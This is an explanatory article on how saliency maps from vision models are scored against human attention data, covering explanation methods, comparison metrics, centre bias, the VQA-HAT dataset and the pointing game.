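# Human attention maps as ground truth for evaluating saliency in vision models

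## What saliency maps and human attention maps are, and what comparing them can show

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns an output such as the name of an object or the answer to a question. The output alone doesn't show which parts of the image led to it. To find out, researchers compute a model saliency map, which is a grid of numbers the size of the image, usually drawn as a heatmap. High numbers mark regions that supposedly mattered to the output. A human attention map is a grid of the same size that shows where people looked, or which regions they marked as needed for a task. Researchers often grade the model's map by computing how well it agrees with the human one.

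The word "saliency" has two meanings in this literature, though researchers use most of the same metrics for both. In the study of eye movements, a saliency model is a program that predicts where people will look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight ways of scoring such programs on the MIT300 benchmark, for which 39 people viewed each of 300 photographs for two seconds with no task. An eye tracker recorded each person's fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one spot), typically four to six per image. Blurring every fixation by about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of sharp vision, turns the points into a continuous map. This human map is by definition the correct answer for a saliency model of this kind, because the model is built to predict it.

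The other meaning comes from work on explaining neural networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for a class. A correct map in this sense describes how the network behaves, which an eye tracker can't measure. Evaluating such a map against human gaze therefore assumes either that a good model uses the same parts of the image as people do or that a good explanation looks the way people expect.

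### How a model saliency map is made

Input gradients are the simplest source. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

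One backward pass through the network yields $w$, and the map takes the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel. The map measures sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel were altered slightly. The most sensitive pixels can differ from the ones the network is using. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed gradient maps for networks that had learned the video game Breakout. The maps peaked around the ball rather than on it, at the places where a ball would have changed the output most.

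Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and builds up stacks of feature maps, coarse grids that each show where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of each one to get a weight, and added the maps up with those weights:

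$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time), and enlarging it to the size of the image produces smooth blobs. However, the map depends on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM produces visibly different maps for "cat" and "dog", while pixel-level gradient methods produce nearly the same map for both.

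Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A sharp drop marks an important region. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball", because a ball was still in view. The method requires one run of the network for every position of the square. The result also depends on the square's size and colour, and a photograph with a grey patch differs somewhat from the images the network was trained on.

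Attention weights belong to a newer design, the transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, or token. In every layer each token takes in content from all the others, and the attention weights set the proportions. The classifier reads its answer off one extra token, so the obvious map is the set of weights linking that token to the patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, working with text, explained why those weights mislead. After a few layers every token already holds a mixture of the others, and a large weight on the seventh token no longer points back to the seventh word. Their remedy, attention rollout, averages the weights of each layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ for the content that each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies through all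 $L$ layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

They tested this on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, blanking out one word at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those changes, and rollout reached 0.71. For a sentiment classifier, rollout raised the correlation with input gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout also ignores the class being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it produces the same map for a cat and a dog in one photograph. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of how attention passes content along, not of the network's exact computation.

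These methods do not agree with one another very well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254. They presented this as evidence for Grad-CAM because three earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, and it does support ranking Grad-CAM above them. But the low correlation also means that two reasonable methods can produce quite different maps of what the same network used.

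### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that many earlier papers had treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

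*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns of edges and texture for a linear classifier. They performed similarly on boats, with average precision of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector model. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through a model, dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions until every pixel has a share. Most of the relevance lay on the boat for the deep network, but on the water underneath for the Fisher vector model.

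Someone asked to mark what makes the picture a boat would mark the hull and the sails, so the Fisher vector model's map would score badly against a human attention map, even though it correctly showed what the model relied on. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both models a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land. The deep network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck, whereas the Fisher vector model found evidence against "boat" and classified the picture as "aeroplane". In other pictures, the boat itself received negative relevance because it hid some of the water. A method that marks the boat as relevant whatever the classifier does would agree well with human attention maps but misrepresent how the Fisher vector model classifies the picture.

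Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Answer keys written by people have the same problem, since they reflect expectations about what the model should do. On this view, agreement with a human attention map measures only plausibility, and some researchers who use these maps treat it that way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, define their plausibility score as similarity to human attention and measure faithfulness separately. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, do the same, arguing that explanations exist for human readers and faithfulness alone is not enough. That is a good reason to measure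 plausibility, but it does not make a plausibility score evidence about the model.

### Three causes of a low score

If the two maps for an image hardly agree, there are several possible causes. The model may have used regions that people ignore, as the boat classifier used water. The model may have used the boat, but the explanation method produced an inaccurate map. Or the human map may be a poor reference, because people looked at things they did not need or passed over regions that would have served just as well. Any of these can produce the same score, because the score measures the model and explanation method together (the model-explanation pipeline) against a human map that has its own errors. The causes can also mask each other. For example, an explanation method that tends to highlight large objects would make the water-based classifier seem to rely on the boat, as people do.

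The choice of explanation method can greatly affect how closely a model's saliency maps match human attention. Ayyar and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to a vision transformer that classifies Mexican buildings by architectural style, and compared the maps with the gaze of people doing the same task. The model, photographs and gaze data were the same for every method, but the average score on one standard measure (normalized scanpath saliency, where zero is chance) ranged from 0.219 for Grad-CAM to 1.13 for a method the researchers had developed. Scores also varied widely from image to image. Someone who had tried only Grad-CAM might have concluded that the model ignores what people look at. The method with the highest score is also not necessarily the one that best reflects what the model uses. A method called gradient × relevance ranked sixth of the seven on this measure but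 tied for second on a test that restores image regions in order of importance and measures how the model's output recovers.

A human attention map depends heavily on what people were doing while their gaze was recorded. Liu and colleagues used data in which participants either named the object in a picture or explained to an imagined child why the label fit the picture. Each image therefore has two human attention maps, and a model's map can match one better than the other. Gaze also follows habits that have little to do with the task. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) lists several that psychologists have documented, including a tendency to look at faces, living things and small, detailed objects.

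In the same study, Liu and colleagues looked at object detectors, which locate every vehicle in a street scene. Counterintuitively, the gaze maps of people searching for vehicles were generally more faithful to the detectors than the gradient-based saliency maps were: removing and restoring regions in the order of human attention tracked the detectors' performance better. A mismatch between the two maps would therefore have been due largely to the saliency method. With image classifiers, by contrast, adjusting the explanation method until its maps looked more human raised plausibility but lowered faithfulness.

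In each of these cases, the conclusion came from an experiment on the model, such as the one using the shipwreck for the boat classifier, and not from comparing maps. Such experiments are imperfect evidence, since nobody has a direct record of what a network used. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, note that researchers rely on indirect measures instead, and that an earlier benchmark found that those measures partly contradict each other. They also describe sanity checks, which test whether a saliency method responds properly to changes in the model or the input. Failing a check is evidence against a method, but passing one does little to show that the method is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of text models, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

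### Scores that compare whole maps

Four scores recur in this literature. All of them take a model saliency map with value $P_i$ at pixel $i$. Two compare it with a continuous human attention map $Q$, and two with the set $F$ of pixels on which fixations fell. (Where the human data are outlines of objects, researchers use other scores, such as the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the outline.)

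Rank correlation, or Spearman's correlation, ignores the values and compares only the order. Both maps have their $n$ pixels ranked from least to most important, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Because every pixel counts equally, the order of pixels in a large background can affect the score more than the few important regions do.

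Pearson correlation keeps the values. It divides the covariance of the two maps by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,Q)}{\sigma(P)\,\sigma(Q)}$$

A region that the model's map wrongly highlights lowers the score as much as one that it wrongly leaves out, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone which kind of error occurred.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean $\mu(P)$ of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages the rescaled values at the fixated pixels:

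$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{P_i-\mu(P)}{\sigma(P)}$$

An NSS of 1 means that the map's values at the points people fixated were, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. The score has no fixed upper limit.

AUC-Judd treats the map as a detector of fixations. At a threshold $t$ the detector predicts a fixation at every pixel with $P_i \ge t$. The true positive rate is the share of fixated pixels it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of unfixated pixels it flags by mistake:

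$$\mathrm{TPR}(t)=\frac{|\{i\in F: P_i\ge t\}|}{|F|}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t)=\frac{|\{i\notin F: P_i\ge t\}|}{n-|F|}$$

Lowering $t$ from the map's highest value to its lowest traces a curve of one rate against the other, and the score is the area under that curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen unfixated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the order of the values, so low values spread over the rest of the image barely lower it.

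The four metrics can give different scores to the same model map. Suppose an image has four regions, to which the model's map assigns 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and the human map assigns 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with one fixation on each of the first two regions. Both maps rank the regions in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. AUC-Judd is also 1. Pearson correlation is only 0.79, because the model's map puts nearly all its weight on the first region. NSS is 0.60, the average of the standardized values at the two fixations, which are 1.73 standard deviations above the map's mean and 0.53 below it.

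### Centre bias and the human ceiling

None of these numbers means much alone. People's fixations cluster in the middle of a picture whatever it shows, partly because photographers put their subject there and partly because of how people view images on a screen. This centre bias raises the score of any map that is bright in the middle. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some saliency models achieved a remarkably higher AUC just by weighting their maps towards the centre or cutting off the borders.

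At the other end, people do not agree perfectly among themselves, so a perfect score may be out of anyone's reach. The human ceiling is the agreement between people's own maps. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated it by letting the fixations of one group predict those of another group of equal size, for groups of 1 to 19 people, and extending the curve to infinitely many observers. They scored several reference maps on MIT300 in the same way:

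| Map used as the prediction | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Human map of a different image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| One person's fixations | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| Infinitely many observers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 |

A blob that ignores the picture reaches an AUC of 0.78, while a real person who looked at it reaches 0.80. The person's score is 71% of the way from chance to the ceiling, but only 14% of the way from the blob to the ceiling. NSS separates the two better, with the person 31% of the way from the blob to the ceiling. The same AUC of 0.80 can therefore look strong or negligible, depending on which reference values a paper reports with it.

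They also have to come from the same images and the same viewers. Knights scored the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary image classifier against gaze-like data from another collection and obtained an AUC-Judd of 0.74 and a Pearson correlation of 0.39. Compared with the table, those figures look like what a centre blob would score. But the strength of centre bias varies with the photographs and the recording procedure, so confirming this would require scoring a blob on the images Knights used.

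Shuffled AUC builds a correction for centre bias into the score. It draws its unfixated pixels from places where people looked in other images, which are mostly central, so a plain centre blob scores only about 0.5. This can overcorrect, because a map gets little credit for correctly marking something important in the middle of the image. Reporting the blob's ordinary score next to the model's avoids that penalty and still shows how large the bias is.

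Researchers also have to choose a ceiling. On MIT300, one person predicts the others with an AUC of 0.80, while a large crowd would reach 0.92. A model that scores 0.80 therefore has "human-level agreement" by the first standard but falls well short by the second. Both standards measure agreement among people, so the boat classifier that relies on water would fall short of either one even if its saliency map were exactly right.

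## VQA-HAT: people sharpen a blurred image to answer a question

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. It suits comparisons with people because the question gives them a reason to look at one part of the image rather than another. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of someone playing a racket sport. People marked the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

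Many VQA systems of the time used attention weights that seemed directly comparable to such maps. These systems divide the image into a grid of cells, use the question to weight each cell, and answer from the question and the weighted sum of the cells' contents. Training adjusts the weights only to make the answers more accurate, so the weights need not fall on sensible regions. Das and colleagues called it "simply fortuitous" that some of the resulting maps make sense to people. To find out whether the weights fall where people look, they collected VQA-HAT (Human ATtention), the first set of human attention maps for this task.

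### Three versions of the sharpening task

Das and colleagues had people use a mouse because recording eye movements for tens of thousands of questions would have been difficult and expensive. In a similar 2015 study, Jiang and colleagues let people move a cursor over a blurred picture to wherever they wanted to look, but gave them no task. For VQA-HAT, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, saw a blurred image and a question. Dragging the mouse over a region sharpened it a little, and going over it again sharpened it more, so the finished map shows how much workers sharpened each region. Sharpening a region is not the same as looking at it, and later datasets such as *VQA-MHUG* (2021) recorded gaze instead.

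Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer when they had seen enough. Some lightly sharpened large areas while searching. Others stopped too early, mostly on counting questions and "Is there ...?" questions, because they couldn't tell that they had missed something. For example, a worker asked to count the visible players in a picture of three might find two, type "2" and leave the third blurred.

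The second version also showed workers the correct answer. They had to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer the question from the result. A worker who knows that there are three players, for example, keeps sharpening until the third one is visible.

In the third version, workers also saw the original sharp image, so they had to imagine what someone who had never seen it would need. Das and colleagues thought this fairly counterintuitive, although having the most information should have helped workers produce the most accurate maps.

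### Checking the maps on other people

To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the questions. If a map had left out something important, these people would tend to answer wrongly. They scored 75.2% on images from the first version, 78.7% on images from the second and 71.2% on images from the third. On the original images people scored 80.0%. (Even sharp images leave them well short of 100%, partly because of the usual scoring rule. As Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, explain, an answer earns full marks only if at least three annotators gave the same one.)

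The second version came within 1.3 points of the original images, so Das and colleagues used it for the full collection. However, the comparison lacks a baseline accuracy for people who see the blurred image with nothing sharpened. Blurring leaves colours and the general layout visible, which may be enough to answer a question such as whether it is a sunny day. The 78.7% accuracy therefore shows that the maps leave out little that people need, but not how much the sharpened regions contributed.

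Showing workers the answer also changes what the maps record. In their November 2016 paper at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, Das and colleagues pointed out that the chosen version has people verify an answer, whereas a VQA model has to find one. The relevant regions can differ between these tasks. For example, someone looking for a dog in a living room would check the floor and the sofa, but a worker who already knows there is no dog has no obvious place to sharpen.

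The full dataset covers 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the original VQA dataset and 1,374 of its 121,512 validation questions. About 800 workers took part. Das and colleagues collected maps from three people for each validation question, which let them measure agreement. Workers earned more by finishing quickly, so they had a reason to sharpen only what they needed. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that some noise remains because people sometimes sharpen a region that turns out to be irrelevant. Qiao and colleagues also found eight blank maps.

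### Scores for two attention models

Das and colleagues tested two VQA models. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN-2) computes attention weights twice in succession from an encoding of the whole question. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), which led the public VQA Challenge at the time, computes separate weights from the words, the phrases and the full question, producing three maps per image. For comparison, they added a fixation predictor by Judd and colleagues (2009), which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. The predictor does not receive the question.

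They shrank every map to a 14 by 14 grid and computed its rank correlation with the human attention map. They used ranks rather than values because a model's "temperature" setting can make the attention weights more peaked or more even without changing their order.

| Map compared with the human maps | All validation questions | After the centre-bias control |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.000 | not reported |
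| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, full question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Fixation predictor | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

Both VQA models matched human attention better than chance, but the fixation predictor, which was not given the question, matched it about twice as well.

The figure of 0.623 between people may look low for a task in which everyone knew the question and the answer. Part of the reason is the metric. Workers leave much of a picture untouched, and all the untouched cells have the same value. Das and colleagues broke these ties by adding a minute amount of random noise to the human maps and averaging over three runs, which puts the untouched cells in random order. Suppose a share $u$ of the cells is untouched. A second map that ranks all the other cells identically, and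 also places them above the untouched ones, then has an expected rank correlation of only

$$\rho = 1 - u^3$$

If two people sharpened exactly the same quarter of an image by the same amounts, $u$ would be 0.75 and their rank correlation would be about 0.58. The same limit applies to a model's map, so its score should be compared with 0.623 rather than 1.

Scores above 0.623 are possible. Qiao and colleagues trained a network to predict the VQA-HAT maps, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.668 with the three annotators' maps. A network can score higher than a person because it learns what thousands of maps have in common, while each person's map has quirks.

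### The centre-bias control

A bias toward the centre of the image explains the fixation predictor's high score. People wrote the VQA questions while looking at the images, and Das and colleagues suspected that they tended to ask about prominent things in the middle. To measure this, the researchers made an artificial map centred on the middle of the image. Its average rank correlation was 0.877 with the fixation predictor's maps and 0.458 with the human attention maps. A map that depends on neither the image nor the question matches the human maps almost as well as the fixation predictor does, and much better than either VQA model.

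They then removed every human map that had a positive rank correlation with the artificial centre map and scored the models again on the remaining maps. HieCoAtt's full-question map now scored highest, at 0.114, and the fixation predictor fell to −0.063, below all four maps from the VQA models. Das and colleagues concluded that, once centre bias is discounted, the VQA models' attention agrees with people's better than the question-blind predictor does.

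That conclusion is reasonable, but the procedure was hard on the fixation predictor. The remaining human maps are ones where people mostly marked things away from the middle, and a program whose maps are nearly always central is bound to do badly on them. A gentler control would keep all the maps and use a partial correlation, which measures the agreement between a model's map $M$ and a human map $H$ that is left after accounting for what each shares with the centre map $C$:

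$$\rho_{MH\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{MH} - \rho_{MC}\,\rho_{HC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MC}^2)(1-\rho_{HC}^2)}}$$

With the three published averages (0.497, 0.877 and 0.458), the formula gives about 0.22 for the fixation predictor. This figure is rough because the formula should be applied to each image separately, but it suggests that the predictor captured something besides the middle of the picture, presumably objects that people both notice and ask about. Doing the same calculation for the VQA models would require their correlations with the centre map, which Das and colleagues did not report.

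They also did not report the size of the reduced set, but the standard errors allow a rough estimate. These rose from 0.004 to between 0.009 and 0.012, so if the scores varied about as much from map to map as before, roughly a ninth to a fifth of the maps remained. The lack of a human ceiling for this set is a bigger gap. A score of 0.114 would be poor if people agreed with one another at 0.6 on these maps, but less so if they agreed at 0.2.

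Das and colleagues reported the same figures in the published version as in their workshop version from earlier that year, but they interpreted the control differently. In the workshop version, they called it promising that the trends among the VQA models stayed the same, whereas at EMNLP they presented this as confirmation that models do not look where people look. Their 2017 journal version has the same main conclusion and adds that training on the human maps improved a model's answers.

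### Whether models look where people look

Das and colleagues' first conclusion was that the models' attention seems to fall on different parts of an image from the ones people choose. This is well supported as a claim about attention weights, since the gap between 0.26 and 0.62 is far too large to be noise when the standard errors are 0.004 or less. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models used different regions to answer, because the researchers never changed an image to see whether the answer changed.

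Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, attribute the result to training models on answers alone, which lets them use any cue that helps separate one answer from another, whether or not it relates to the meaning of the question. The original VQA dataset made this easier because models could often guess the answer from the question's wording. To counter this, its second edition pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that guesses from the wording barely needs the image, so its attention weights can fall almost anywhere.

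But the explanation method could produce the same low score. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied six explanation methods to a single large vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images and answers in free text) and scored each against VQA-HAT. Raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.015 with the human maps, attention rollout −0.010 and Grad-CAM 0.020. A method that combines attention weights with gradients scored −0.153 across all layers and 0.171 when restricted to the last twelve. Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, reached 0.250. The score depended heavily on the method, as it did for the seven methods that Ayyar and colleagues compared, and here it ranged from mild disagreement with people to a level close to that of the 2016 systems.

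Shen also removed patches of the image in the order each map ranks them, and in a second test restored them to a blurred image in that order, recording the model's confidence in its answer each time. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on object detectors. Shen included the human attention maps in both tests. Over the first 30% of patches, removal in the human order left an average of 0.589 of the model's confidence (lower is better), and restoration brought back 0.502 (higher is better). GLIMPSE, the best of the computed maps, scored 0.617 and 0.424.

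So the regions people had sharpened mattered more to the model than the regions any of the six methods picked. This is strong evidence that a correlation of 0.25 or less does not prove a model ignores what people look at. The restoration test may somewhat favour the human maps, because the workers also started from a blurred image. The removal test does not have this problem, and the human maps were narrowly ahead there too. These results do not establish what SAN-2 and HieCoAtt did in 2016, because nobody has run these tests on them with the VQA-HAT maps.

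When the human map and the model's map disagree, the human map is sometimes more likely to be wrong. For one image, the question was what type of tennis court it showed. The human map was densest on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange clay and the lines, and the model correctly answered that it was a clay court. The answer depends on the surface, so a low score here reflects the worker's behavior more than the model's. Zhang and colleagues also show a case in which a model's attention looked more accurate than the VQA-HAT map. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

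### Whether more accurate models match people better

Das and colleagues also concluded that VQA models "seem to be (slightly) better correlated with humans" as they become more accurate. SAN-2 answered 58.9% of questions correctly, and its attention maps had a rank correlation of 0.249 with human ones. HieCoAtt answered 62.1% correctly and had a correlation of 0.264.

The difference of 0.015 is two to three times its standard error (treating the two scores as independent), so it is probably not due to chance. But the difference depends on which of HieCoAtt's three maps represents the model. The word-level map scored 0.246, slightly below SAN-2, and the three maps span a range of 0.018, which is larger than the difference between the models. The centre-bias control somewhat supports the conclusion, because all three HieCoAtt maps scored above SAN-2 on the reduced set, although only the full-question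 map did so by a clear margin.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. SAN-2 and HieCoAtt differ in design as well as accuracy, and the difference in design could explain why one model's attention weights are closer to people's. Das and colleagues rightly qualified their conclusion with "seem" and "slightly", and said that later models would allow a more thorough test. But *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* repeats the conclusion without those qualifiers, as if it were established.

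Results from later models have not confirmed it. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) scored two large vision-language models on VQA-HAT. The rank correlations were −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, so both models' maps tended to rank the regions that people marked lower than the rest. Taken at face value, these scores mean that agreement with people became much worse over a decade of progress.

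But the explanation method had also changed. Xing and colleagues used a mask over the image rather than attention weights. Their method searches for pixels that lower the model's confidence when hidden and raise it when restored, with a penalty for marking too many. Shen argues that this penalty favours scattered pixels over whole regions and may have produced the negative scores. The comparison is loose because, as Shen acknowledges, GLIMPSE's 0.250 came from a different model and possibly a different subset of questions. But the two studies' scores differ by 0.45, thirty times the difference on which the original conclusion rests. Testing whether accuracy and agreement rise together requires applying the same explanation method to many models, and even then the method may suit some designs better than others.

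Xing and colleagues did not regard the negative scores as a defect. They saw a model's focus as a fact about the model that need not match where people focus.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

Das and colleagues ended their paper with the unsolved problem that a map could meet the requirement of sufficiency by marking the whole image. A region is sufficient if a person can answer the question from that region alone. If someone asks what animal is in the picture, the part showing a cat is sufficient, and so is any larger region that contains the cat.

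Ideally, the map would also be necessary, which Das and colleagues describe as being the smallest region from which people can still answer accurately. They considered this ill-posed as long as regions are made of pixels. If some of a cat's pixels are blacked out at random, people will still recognise the cat, so those pixels were not needed. The same is true of a different random selection. No particular pixel is necessary, and there may be many smallest regions with little in common. The cat's head might be enough, and so might its body and tail.

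A model can score low even when neither it nor the worker has made a mistake. If two separate regions are each enough to answer a question, a worker who has to sharpen as little as possible will mark one of them, and a model that uses the other will score badly. In an example from Shen, annotators were asked whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. They marked the body of the boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash, and the model answered correctly. The problem hardly arises for some other questions. Someone counting three players needs to see all three, so if a model's map leaves one out, either the model guessed or the map misrepresents what it used.

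The check with the second group of people tested only whether the sharpened regions were sufficient to answer the question. A test of whether they were necessary would blur those regions, leave the rest of the image sharp, and check whether people could still answer. If they often could, the human attention maps would show only one of several good ways to answer. Shen's removal test is a version of this for a model. The model kept on average 59% of its confidence while the 30% of patches that people had marked most strongly were being removed, so it was also using other parts of the image or the wording of the question.

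Das and colleagues suggested that the question of necessity might make sense in a "semantic" space, where the units carry meaning, but didn't say what that space should be. Whole objects are an obvious choice of unit. They work for the players and the cat, but less well for Qiao and colleagues' example question of whether all the children are paying attention to the class. A person can't answer that from any single object and has to look at most of the room.

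## The pointing game: object outlines as the answer key

Human attention maps like those in VQA-HAT take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to go through every image and question. Object outlines are easier to get, because several large photo collections already include a box or traced outline around every chair, dog and bus, drawn to train and test object detectors. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used these outlines to grade saliency maps in a test they called the pointing game, which many later researchers adopted. Medical researchers compute a similar hit rate from radiologists' outlines.

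People can determine where an object is more easily than which parts of a scene someone needs to see, so object outlines are less noisy than the human attention maps in VQA-HAT. But using outlines as the answer key assumes that a classifier finds its evidence on the object itself. The boat classifier that relied on water would fail most rounds of the pointing game, even if its saliency maps were accurate.

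### The rules

In each round, the researchers take a photograph and an object category that appears in it, such as "dog". The explanation method produces a map of the classifier's evidence for "dog", and only the highest point of this map counts. If the point lies on any annotated dog, the round is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss. With $H_c$ hits and $M_c$ misses in category $c$, and $C$ categories in all, the score is

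$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{H_c}{H_c+M_c}$$

Averaging over categories gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. Suppose a method scores 900 hits in 1,000 rounds for "person" and 5 hits in 10 rounds for "toaster". Its average score is 70%, although it hit the target in about 90% of all rounds. The averaging can also distort results from small samples. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, used a software package that counts a category as 0% if the sample has no photograph of it. Grad-CAM scored 57.1% on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 object categories, but only 48.9% on the first 100. Sagemüller and Verdier attribute the drop mainly to the missing categories.

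The annotations supply the category, so the classifier need not have recognised the object. Zhang and colleagues intended this because they wanted to compare maps, not classifiers. However, a round still counts if the classifier overlooked the dog, even though it may then have no evidence for "dog" that a map could show.

They also widened every target by 15 pixels on every side because some maps are very coarse. They had resized the photographs to 224 pixels on the shorter side, and one method produced maps only seven cells across. Each cell covers 32 pixels, so the peak can be off by about 16. The margin hardly matters for a bus that fills the picture, but it roughly quadruples the target's area for an object 30 pixels square.

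A photograph with one large object is too easy a test, so Zhang and colleagues reported a second score for a difficult subset. It contains the rounds in which objects of the target category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

### Comparing scores with the image centre

Zhang and colleagues ran the game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, where the targets are boxes, and 40,137 from COCO, where they are traced outlines. As a baseline, they scored a "method" that always points at the middle of the image. These are the percentages for GoogLeNet, the classifier on which most methods did best:

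| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Input gradients | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping (a forerunner of Grad-CAM) | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

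Excitation backprop is the method that Zhang and colleagues were introducing. It starts with a probability of 1 at the output for the chosen class and passes this probability down through the network. Each neuron $i$ divides its share among the neurons $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to their activation $a_j$ and the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection, with negative weights set to zero:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j\,\max(w_{ji},0)}{\sum_k a_k\,\max(w_{ki},0)}$$

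The contrastive version computes a second map for an imaginary opposite class, such as "not an elephant", and subtracts it from the first. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map mostly highlighted the elephant.

The best method scores 85.1% on VOC, but always pointing at the center of the image scores 69.5%. The method therefore closes about half of the gap between this baseline and 100%. On COCO, where objects are smaller and less central, it closes a little over a third. Layer-wise relevance propagation with an older classifier, CNN-S, scored 68.1% on VOC, which is below the baseline.

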